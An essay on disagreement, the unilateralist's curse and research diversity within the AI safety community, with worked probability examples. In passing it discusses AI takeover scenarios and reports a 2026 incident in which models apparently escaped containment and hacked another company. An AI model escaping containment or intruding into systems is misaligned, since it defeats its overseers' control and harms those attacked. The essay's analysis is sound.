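# Coordination and intellectual independence among people working on existential risk

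## Who are the people concerned, and what do they share and dispute?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss need not kill anyone. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher whom Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), described a possible future in which AI systems come to run an economy that hardly needs human input, it eventually stops making sense for people to be in charge, and humanity lives on in something like a wildlife reserve. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also appear on most lists of existential risks, but the liveliest recent disputes are about advanced AI.

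The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable systems. Others work at universities, non-profit research groups, government institutes or campaign groups such as PauseAI, which calls for a temporary halt to AI development.

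Many people came to the subject through one of two older communities. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, gave AI safety many of its early people and much of its early funding. Some outsiders dislike it, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes it as a philosophical movement with a "doom-laden outlook" on AI. The rationalist community centers on LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning and, from early on, AI risk. Essays by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* supplied many of the field's founding arguments. The two communities share many members, though many AI safety researchers now belong to neither.

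The field is small. Organisations devoted to AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 figure is probably an undercount, since it leaves out academics who do the same work without the label. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people who work on safety at the companies building AI systems might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

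Any headcount also depends on what "AI safety" means, which people dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so that work on biased algorithms or breaches of privacy would belong to it as much as work on extinction. They think many AI safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but still treat bias and privacy as marginal. The field's boundary affects who collaborates with whom, what gets funding and whom politicians invite as experts. The disputes relevant here arose among people who use the narrower sense, in which AI safety is about catastrophe.

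Those people agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that somebody should be working to prevent it now. The "effective accelerationists" in Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), by contrast, want AI to advance as fast as possible and make little of the dangers. Ordinary AI researchers fall somewhere in between. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 of them and got 111 replies. The replies clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control and as an agent that they may not be able to control. Asked to rate the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27, industry engineers and researchers 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. Only about ten safety researchers replied, and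 most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their average is a poor guide to how much safety researchers differ among themselves.

### A field more divided than it looks

McLean's interviews are a better guide to that, if by now an old one. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published them in May 2024. McLean had spoken to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, the first year of GPT-4, in conversations that followed a common list of questions but could wander. He asked:

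- what the first human-level AI would look like, and when it would arrive (by "human-level" he meant able to do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person);
- whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, how, and with what probability;
- what the AI safety community would have done, in a world where its actions prevented such a catastrophe;
- which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, and whether it could backfire;
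- what big mistakes the community had made.

He also asked people to answer from their own understanding of the world and to avoid deference, which means adopting a view because a trusted person or group holds it, without judging the arguments oneself.

McLean concluded that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the classic story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. Seven wanted regulation, while two said they were not enthusiastic about it. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, with six votes in favour and two against. There was no consensus on past mistakes. Nine interviewees complained of too much abstract theory, eight of insularity,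 and four of too little independent thought. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing, even though worry about safety had played some part in the founding of each.

Seven interviewees accepted the takeover story, but the other ten did not necessarily doubt it, because not every topic came up in every conversation. McLean also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would make almost any field look divided. But nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential group with strong views on AI takeover. Many of the interviewees criticised MIRI, so the interviews cover only one side of at least one large disagreement.

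### Values, facts and strategy

People who argue about what the community should do may be disagreeing about values, facts or strategy, and how to resolve the disagreement depends on which it is.

Two people who assign the same probability to every possible future can still disagree because of their values, and no forecast would settle their disagreement. Suppose one thinks extinction is the worst thing that could happen, because it would prevent all future generations from existing. The other holds a suffering-focused ethics, which gives special priority to preventing suffering, and most fears s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. If a project would make humanity more likely to survive and spread through space, the first person would consider it plainly good. The second would want to know what those future lives would be like, and might prefer to spend the money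 on making the worst futures less likely.

Disagreements about facts are mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might come. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts it at effectively zero. LeCun is not part of the AI safety community, but estimates within it vary almost as widely. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a closed summit for leaders in existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. They also estimated the year by which there was an even chance of AI that could automate more than 90 per cent of today's jobs. Those answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. The organisers had picked these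 people because they already worked on such risks, which should have narrowed the range.

The percentages reflect disagreements about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Adam Gleave told McLean to imagine an AI system no cleverer than himself that could run as a thousand copies working without rest. He thought it could do serious damage and perhaps take over. Alex Turner did not think a takeover would happen that way. In older arguments, AI was like a literal-minded genie that misreads every wish, but language models had turned out to be able to infer what people meant from a few words. He expected that if an AI took over, it would be because a human had asked it to.

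That was before July 2026, when, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which alarmed researchers at several companies. The incident does not refute Turner, who was talking about takeover rather than break-ins. But it can reasonably change people's minds in a dispute about facts, though it has no bearing on whether extinction is worse than suffering.

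They also disagree about strategy. Filan told McLean that the community mostly played an "inside game", joining the companies to make them more careful, whereas environmentalists had mostly pressured oil companies from outside. He found it hard to say which works better. Others prefer to do their research outside the companies, press for regulation, or try to halt development.

The choice between slowing down and stopping has become much more pressing since those interviews. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up, but said explicitly that he did not mean stopping. David Krueger, a machine learning professor and one of McLean's 17 interviewees, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development" in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.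 Some employees at the companies were urging their executives to pause. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind the month before, and The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* quotes him on the "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years.

People who want a slowdown still disagree with one another. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, reports that the sophisticated position among those around her is to worry a lot about over-regulation. She thinks this badly misjudges the stakes, because the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from failing to stop it. She also doubts some colleagues' fear that a halt would last forever, and she doubts that involving the public is very dangerous.

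Disagreements about strategy often come from disagreements about facts, and the people arguing could fail to notice this. Among the leaders who answered in February 2026, those who expected AI able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into reducing the danger of AI systems seizing control, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

### Four ways to object

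A person who disagrees with someone's work can say that a claim is false, that a project is useless or that it is harmful, or can penalize the author. People often confuse these responses.

In discussing the literal-minded genie, Turner said that a claim was false. The proper reply is evidence or argument, and only projects that relied on the claim might need to change. Adrià Garriga-Alonso made a different kind of criticism when he told McLean that several highly theoretical research programmes were unlikely to end up helping with safety. Their theorems might all be true, but if he is right, the loss is the researchers' time and money, plus any better work they would otherwise have done.

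Calling a project harmful implies that other people have a stake in it. Holly Elmore, who favours a pause, thought that much of the community's behind-the-scenes work had been "net negative", and Gleave said that the community's whole record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Critics often point to capability externalities, the unintended contributions that safety projects make to more powerful AI systems. Studying how a network works in order to make it safe may also show its developers how to make it stronger. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that work is harmful if it adds raw power and nothing to understanding or control, but that work which helps hugely with understanding and control is good to do, even though a lot of it will speed up progress somewhat. So showing that a project speeds up AI is not enough to show that it does harm on balance.

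People can punish someone for a view without arguing against it. They can withdraw a job offer, refuse a grant, withhold an invitation, or show open contempt. These are forms of social pressure, which is approval or disapproval that rewards or penalises a belief or project regardless of the reasons for it. Richard Ngo raised a mild case with McLean when he observed that the community favours people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. An organisation that hires this way may only want colleagues who care about its purpose, but to an applicant who finds the arguments weak, it still looks like a penalty for an honest opinion.

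The effect of a criticism depends on who makes it and how others take it. A colleague who calls a project useless over lunch is giving an opinion, but the same remark from the person who decides on next year's grant may mean that the funding is about to stop, whether or not the speaker intended a threat. A critic who calls a project harmful may want only a reply, but others may take the criticism as a reason to shun the people who run it.

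People who want to prevent a catastrophe have reason to restrain one another, because a single group acting alone can do damage that everyone bears, and because the group most optimistic about a risky idea is the most likely to try it (the "unilateralist's curse"). They have few formal ways to do this and rely mostly on criticism, reputation and the decisions of a small number of funders. These can also silence someone who is right, and four of McLean's 17 experts already thought that too few people in the field were thinking for themselves.

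## Why would people with the same goal need to restrain one another?

Suppose scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences, but it might also help somebody make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. Although all of the scientists wanted to protect people, the one who worried least about the risk decided for everyone.

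The story comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which calls the problem the "unilateralist's curse". It can arise whenever several well-meaning people could each take some action alone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would help. Some will overestimate the benefit and others will underestimate it. Because any one of them can act, the outcome depends on whoever overestimates it most. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

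Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, partly for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The arithmetic

Let V be the true value of an action, positive if the action does good and negative if it does harm. Each of N people estimates V, and each estimate is off by a random error. The errors are independent of one another and follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with a spread, or standard deviation, of σ. Anyone whose estimate is positive acts. The probability that at least one person acts is

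1 − Φ(−V/σ)^N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below x.

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1 and σ = 1. A single person acts only if her error is greater than 1, so she acts 16 per cent of the time and holds back the other 84 per cent. The chance that five people all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so 58 per cent of the time at least one of them does the harmful thing. With twenty people the figure is 97 per cent. If the five voted instead, the harmful action would go ahead only if at least three of them made the same mistake, which happens about 3 per cent of the time.

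The people in this example are all unselfish and equally good judges. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

The chance that somebody acts depends heavily on how bad the action is. If V = −2, it is only 11 per cent among the five, because almost everyone can see the harm. With a hundred people, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The curse therefore matters most for actions that are hard to judge or that many people could take. Far more people can publish a dangerous idea on a forum than can start a frontier AI company.

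There is some evidence that people behave like this. The working paper *It Only Takes One* reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. People often acted when their own information made action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being the only one to blame if things went badly, and this reduced the excess of action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Some decisions about AI fit that description, so the experiments are weaker evidence of overconfidence among a few company executives than among a few thousand forum users.

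### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to do this.

The obvious solution is to talk. If the five people in the example shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would go wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. But discussion is slow, and people may not know who else could take the same action. Sometimes sharing the information is the dangerous act, as with the virus. And people who have heard the same facts and arguments still disagree.

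A person who cannot consult anyone can still correct her own estimate of an action's value. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case everyone else probably thought the action was a bad idea. She should therefore estimate its value on that assumption. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, using a version of the model where good and bad proposals are equally common. A lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the threshold should be 0.54, and with four it should be 1. If four people follow this rule, a project with V = −1 goes ahead about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. The rule also prevents a good project with V = +1 about 6 per cent of the time, when otherwise somebody would almost certainly have done it.

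Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, is more hopeful, and points out that the curse has its full effect only on people who naively follow their own impressions. Suppose each of five people has a 75 per cent chance of judging a project correctly, and good and bad projects are equally likely. If one person favours the project and learns that the other four do not, the chance that it is good falls below 4 per cent, so she should not act. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody ever acts, and she can't infer what the others believe from their inaction. She should then trust her own judgment after all, which makes the reasoning circular.

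The mathematical solution is for each person who favours the project to decide at random whether to go ahead. With fifteen people, each should go ahead with a probability of about 15 per cent. A bad project then happens 43 per cent of the time rather than 99 per cent, but 18 per cent of the time nobody carries out a good one. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad. So even people who reason perfectly do much better if they can decide together.

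People who cannot agree can still leave the decision to the group. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Each person keeps her opinion and may keep arguing for it, but she follows existing laws and customs, or the result of a vote. If no vote can be held, she follows the result she thinks it would have had. Even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring the risk in the example back down from 58 to 16 per cent.

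Scientists have done this successfully at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should get a vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people who can take the action, because they are easy to identify. But the result may affect millions of others, and some people can't act only because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among frontier AI companies, for example, would leave out people who didn't found one because they thought it would be a mistake.

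### When one objection is enough

Now suppose that the project is good, with V = +1, and that any one of five people can block it. It goes ahead only if all five estimates are positive, which happens 42 per cent of the time. The other 58 per cent of the time, somebody underestimates it and stops it. The calculation is the same as before with the sign reversed. For five people and σ = 1, the different rules compare like this:

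| Rule | Harmful project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may block | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

Giving everyone a veto stops harmful projects, but it also blocks good ones very often. That tradeoff is good if the harmful projects would be catastrophic and the good ones merely useful, but terrible if most proposals are good and badly needed.

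Bostrom and colleagues cover this reversed case, using the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under their principle, people should be as reluctant to spoil a project alone as to start one alone. Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, accordingly advises anyone who could block a project single-handedly to raise their estimate of its benefits (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016). People who cite the curse as a reason for caution often leave out this advice about blocking.

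Bostrom and colleagues give examples of formal vetoes and of cases where everyone has to take part, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. They do not discuss informal disapproval, but the same arithmetic applies whenever one person's disapproval is enough to stop something. Aaron Scher gives a hypothetical example in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer written for a forum. If a grant needs the agreement of all ten managers of a fund and one is against it, the project gets no money, even though the other nine experts thought it was a good idea. By contrast, a researcher who can apply to ten separate funders needs only one of them to say yes, so a bad project may find money too easily.

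Most disapproval is weaker than a veto. A senior researcher's contempt may discourage a younger colleague without making the work impossible. But weak disapproval adds up. If each of the five people above objects whenever her estimate is negative, and each objection has only an even chance of ending the project, a good project will still be abandoned 34 per cent of the time. The objectors may not know that they ended it, because the younger colleague may just choose another topic, and nobody will see what the abandoned one would have produced. Harmful projects, by contrast, tend to leave visible damage, so a community that learns from its mistakes will mostly learn to be more cautious.

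People can still criticize projects they dislike. When five critics explain their reasons, they are sharing information, which is the best remedy in the table. The problem arises when the person who wants to do the project has to satisfy all of them. Before using influence over jobs or money to stop a project that others support, a critic should ask why those people reached a different conclusion.

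### Side effects and a shared reputation

Restraint can make sense even when only one group can act, because a project has side effects on people who had no part in it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reviewed 29 technical research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and discussed the possible harm from each. They included directions that might have bad side effects, because excluding them would have left "a very empty document". They mention, for example, that a safety technique could work on today's systems, give people false confidence, and fail on more powerful ones.

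Capability externalities are another side effect. Suppose a safety team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. The team gets a safer model and a good paper. But the model is also more useful, so the company earns more from it and can build the next one sooner. That leaves everyone else who works on safety with less time. The team may want to take this into account, but the harm is spread over hundreds of other people's projects and is hard to see from within its own. An engineer who trains large models might recognise at once that the method would speed up AI development, so the team has a good reason to ask around before it publishes.

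It has no good reason to give up all such work, since, as Cotra argued, the gain in safety may be worth some acceleration. The acceleration may also be small. If other researchers would have found the method two months later, publishing it brings more powerful systems forward by two months at most. Two people can agree that a project has a capability externality and still disagree about whether it speeds up capabilities by two days or two years. Asking the team to estimate the speed-up and defend the estimate would do more to settle that disagreement than accusing it of "doing capabilities work".

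The members of a small field also share a reputation. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* illustrates this with groups that campaign for the fair treatment of AI systems that may have morally important experiences. Any one group could try to start an AI rights movement or get a law passed, and doing so too early could provoke a backlash that damages every other group's prospects. In the essay's example, ten organisations each judge whether it is too soon to turn the issue into a national political fight, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is then 65 per cent. If internal and outside critics first reviewed each group's plans and cut its error rate from 10 to 3 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

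The AI safety community is vulnerable in the same way, because politicians and journalists often treat it as a single body. If one group predicts a catastrophe by a certain date and it doesn't happen, a minister may stop listening to groups that never made the prediction. The group that made it gets the publicity and perhaps donations, but all the groups share the loss of trust.

But people can use an argument about reputation against nearly anything unpopular, including true claims. A researcher who publicly says that the usual forecasts are wrong, or that a respected organisation has done harm, may embarrass the whole field. If colleagues persuade her to keep quiet, they avoid the embarrassment for now but hide information that outsiders need to decide how far to trust the field. If outsiders find out later, the field will probably lose more trust than if she had spoken up. Protecting the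 field's reputation is a much better reason to restrain recklessness or exaggeration than to restrain honest disagreement.

### How far the argument holds

The best-known objection to the principle of conformity is that much progress came from people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and presumably most of the people with access to them would have voted against the leak. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that their principle also seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they called this embarrassing.

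Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others. In Ellsberg's case, the imaginary vote could also include the American public, who might well have wanted the Pentagon Papers published. Their most interesting reply is that people may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them back towards the right amount of independence. But if people are still too deferential, removing the curse without reducing the deference would make things worse, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge.

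*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that people are still far too deferential. They imitate those around them and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters lose funding and promotions. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the essay argues that the dangers are already widely understood. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm rather than a general rule against acting alone.

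Some of the essay's examples are poor because the unilateralist's curse is about people who share a goal and misjudge how to reach it. Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, are both praised in the essay, but they faced people with opposite goals. The demand for a specific harm is mostly sound, because it gives the other side something to answer. It fails when describing the harm would itself spread dangerous information. In those cases, a private conversation with a few informed people may have to be enough.

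Armstrong accepts the theory but objects that society usually has the problem under control. A chemist whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if there are signs of side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. Most new businesses fail, yet it is good that people start them. Individual caution matters where no such safeguards exist. Armstrong's danger signs are small chances of disaster, weak regulation and new technology, and he thought future AI would combine all three. That seems right for training or releasing a dangerous model, but most of what the AI safety community does is closer to the chemist's work. If a team runs a small experiment or writes a speculative paper based on a bad idea, other people have plenty of chances to catch the mistake.

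That is partly because most such mistakes can be undone. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse is milder when an action is reversible, although people still waste effort undoing it. A funder can end a grant, but nobody can take back a published method. Blocking a project is often reversible too, since a project that fails to get money this year can apply again. But many people in the field expect AI to automate most jobs within a decade, so a delay of a few years may amount to a refusal.

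The argument also assumes that everyone has the same values. Someone who most wants to prevent extinction and someone who most fears s-risks have no single V to estimate, so a vote between them decides whose values win rather than correcting a mistake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests bargaining as a remedy. In its example, two groups whose plans would undermine each other can both drop them in favour of a third plan that neither likes best, and this would also work for groups with different values. But a commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* thinks the curse applies to effective altruists more than to most people, because a similar idea of the common good drew them together. That is probably true of their broad aims, but people who give priority to survival still disagree with people who give priority to suffering.

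The assumption of independent errors matters most for a small community whose members read the same essays and talk to the same people. If the errors of the five people in the first example have a correlation of one half, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with the harmful project falls from 58 to 41 per cent, because they tend to be right or wrong together. But the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3 to 11 per cent. If they all thought exactly alike, both figures would be 16 per cent, and consulting one another would not reduce the risk.

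Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case in which nine people in ten take their opinion from the same guru. Anyone who agrees with the guru seems to have a huge majority behind them, though the nine have contributed only one opinion. The tenth person, who worked out a different answer alone, looks like a reckless loner. The commenter therefore wants people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which means forming their own views of the world and combining them before any important action.

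## What does a field lose when everyone is pressed towards one approach?

A field can pursue several research approaches at once, whereas it must settle on one answer when it decides whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Pursuing several can be the best policy even when everyone agrees about which approach is the most promising.

### Mill on silencing opinions

The classic defence of intellectual independence, in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it as well as those who hold it. If the opinion is true, those who reject it lose the chance to correct a mistake. Feeling certain that it is false doesn't rule this out, because earlier generations felt just as certain of things that now look absurd. If the opinion is partly true, which Mill thought was the most common case, the accepted view continues to lack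 whatever the silenced one gets right.

Even a completely false opinion is useful, because people who never meet opposition forget the reasons for their own view and repeat it as a formula. Mill wanted people to hear objections from someone who believes them, since a teacher summarising an opponent's case usually weakens it.

People sometimes want to suppress an opinion because they think it is harmful, whether or not it is true. For example, colleagues may ask a researcher to keep quiet about doubts that could frighten off donors. Mill replied that the usefulness of an opinion is as open to dispute as its truth, so the colleagues are still claiming to know better than the researcher they are silencing.

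He worried about social pressure as much as about the law. If people depend on others' goodwill for their income, the threat of losing that income can silence them as effectively as prison. They keep their unpopular opinions but disguise them, so nobody refutes the bad ones or learns from the good ones.

John Stuart Mill thought persecution had often succeeded in suppressing true opinions, and that their only advantage was that somebody would rediscover them in the course of ages. People who expect powerful AI soon can't wait that long, so suppressing a correct minority view would harm them more than it harmed most of the societies Mill had in mind.

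But he also thought that actions should be less free than opinions. His argument supports a researcher's right to say that her colleagues are working on the wrong thing, but it does not show that anyone should pay her to work on something else.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave a reason to pay a researcher to pursue an approach that looks less promising. The division of cognitive labour is the spread of researchers over several approaches to one problem. Kitcher imagined chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them, and "They are still working on the problem." Only guessing and building models would have found the answer.

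A small example of the kind Kitcher analysed shows what such a group loses. Suppose ten researchers can choose between approaches A and B. If n of them work on an approach, its chance of success is

A: 0.5(1 − 0.7^n)

B: 0.3(1 − 0.7^n)

Here approach A has a 50 per cent chance of being workable, and approach B has a 30 per cent chance. If an approach is workable, each person on it has a 30 per cent chance of making it work, so the chance that all n people fail is 0.7^n.

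Someone working alone should choose A, which gives her a 15 per cent chance of success against 9 per cent for B. But if all ten choose A, their chance is only 49 per cent. If six work on A and four on B, A succeeds 44 per cent of the time and B 23 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.44)(1 − 0.23) = 0.57

The split does better because each extra person on the same approach adds less than the last. If A is workable, nine people will find the solution 96 per cent of the time, so the tenth adds only 0.6 of a percentage point to the group's overall chance of success. Moving that person to B raises the overall chance from 49 to 53 per cent, which is about half of the possible gain. Even if B had only a 5 per cent chance of being workable, the group would do slightly better with one person on it.

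All ten researchers, including the four on B, can still believe that A is more promising. Kitcher's historical examples are people who persisted with theories that most of their colleagues had rejected. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists thought they had shown that no force could be large enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. A handful of chemists kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. They were wrong, but Kitcher thinks chemistry was still better off for having given the theory every last chance.

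The figure of 57 per cent depends on the two approaches failing independently. They might both rely on the same mistaken assumption, so that B can work only if A can. Kitcher, to keep his algebra simple, assumed the opposite extreme, in which they can't both succeed. The same six-four split then gives very different results:

| How A and B are related | All ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
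| B is workable only if A is | 49% | 47% |
| Independent | 49% | 57% |
| At most one can succeed | 49% | 67% |

Counting a field's research directions can make the field look more varied than it is. If five AI safety projects all need AI companies to adopt their results voluntarily, they will probably all fail if the companies refuse. A sixth project that adds a new technique but needs the same cooperation would protect the field less than one that could work without that cooperation.

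### Who would choose the worse bet?

If people work on whatever seems most likely to succeed, nobody will choose B. Kitcher suggested that ambition could solve the problem. Suppose whoever finds the solution wins a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to find it. With all ten on A, each has about a 5 per cent chance of winning. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 9 per cent chance, so people start moving. If we ignore, as Kitcher did, the possibility that both approaches succeed, they stop when seven are on A and three are on B. Although each person only wants the prize, the group then does almost exactly as well as it would with the best split.

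Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule spreads researchers among programmes in a way that benefits society. Under this rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close others were. A researcher has to weigh the chance that a programme succeeds against the credit she would get if it did, so not everyone joins the favourite. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings hold up when others repeat the work, and that the priority rule itself discourages people from repeating it.

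The objection is especially serious for AI safety. Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer, but nobody can yet check whether a technique would control an AI system far more powerful than today's. Credit may then go to the kind of work that colleagues already admire, which would give ambitious researchers good reason to stay close to it.

*Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a forum post, argues that people who only want the truth need not all work on the slightly better theory, because they could see that a neglected one needed workers. Kitcher accepts that people could reason like this, but calls it an altruistic ideal that differs from what philosophers usually mean by rationality. That ideal may be more realistic among effective altruists, who often choose problems because others neglect them. But they would need to know how many people already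 work on each approach, and their colleagues would have to accept that someone can choose the less promising one for good reasons.

### Giving up too soon

In the example, everyone knew the odds from the start. Real researchers have to learn them from results, and they get few results about an approach that nobody is trying.

In the nineteenth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs. He had used a stain that hardly shows the bacterium responsible, but the study was careful and convincing, and most researchers turned to stomach acid as the explanation. About thirty years passed before Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the right explanation, for which they later won a Nobel Prize. The researchers who gave up on bacteria had not been careless,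 but because they gave up together, little new evidence appeared that could have revealed the mistake.

The model in Zollman (2007), *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, shows how this can happen. It works roughly like this:

1. A group of doctors has an old drug that works 50 per cent of the time. A new drug works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and they don't know which. In fact the new drug is better.
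2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. She gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and adjusts her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. The doctors repeat this until they all use the old drug or are all almost certain that the new one is better.

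Suppose a group of doctors is choosing between an old drug and a new one that is in fact better. If every doctor sees everyone's results, one unlucky run of patients can persuade them all to drop the new drug at once. They then learn nothing more about it, so the mistake is permanent. In a ring, where each doctor sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, fewer doctors see the unlucky run. Others keep using the new drug, and everyone may eventually be persuaded by their results. Doctors in the ring take longer to settle on a drug, but they choose the better one more often.

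This result is well known but fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model under many more conditions. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time and disappeared when it worked 52.5 per cent of the time. The advantage also shrank as the group or the number of patients grew. Less communication helped only when learning was hard, with few researchers, small samples and almost no difference between the options.

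AI safety may well meet those conditions. Its few technical researchers are spread over many directions, and experiments on current AI systems are weak evidence about which direction will matter for later systems. But even in hard cases, Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to share less information when information is already scarce. They would rather some people stubbornly kept testing the option that looks worse, or that nobody abandoned an option until there was enough evidence against it. In AI safety, this would mean publishing failed experiments widely, but not abandoning a research direction after a single failure.

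### Pressure to agree

The doctors in Zollman's model change their minds only because of evidence, but real doctors also care what their colleagues think. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, began requiring student doctors to wash their hands before they delivered babies. About 10 per cent of the mothers in his clinic had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in a neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives. The death rate fell sharply, but other physicians took offence at the suggestion that their hands were dirty and refused to adopt the practice.

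Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use this case to introduce a model much like Zollman's, with conformity added. Each researcher gives each option the score

estimated success rate + k × (neighbours using it − neighbours using the other)

and chooses the option with the higher score. The number k measures how much she wants to do what the others do. In groups of ten with random connections, choosing between options that worked 50 and 55 per cent of the time, everyone ended up using the better one in 96 per cent of simulations when k was close to zero. With k = 0.1, this fell to 55 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin.

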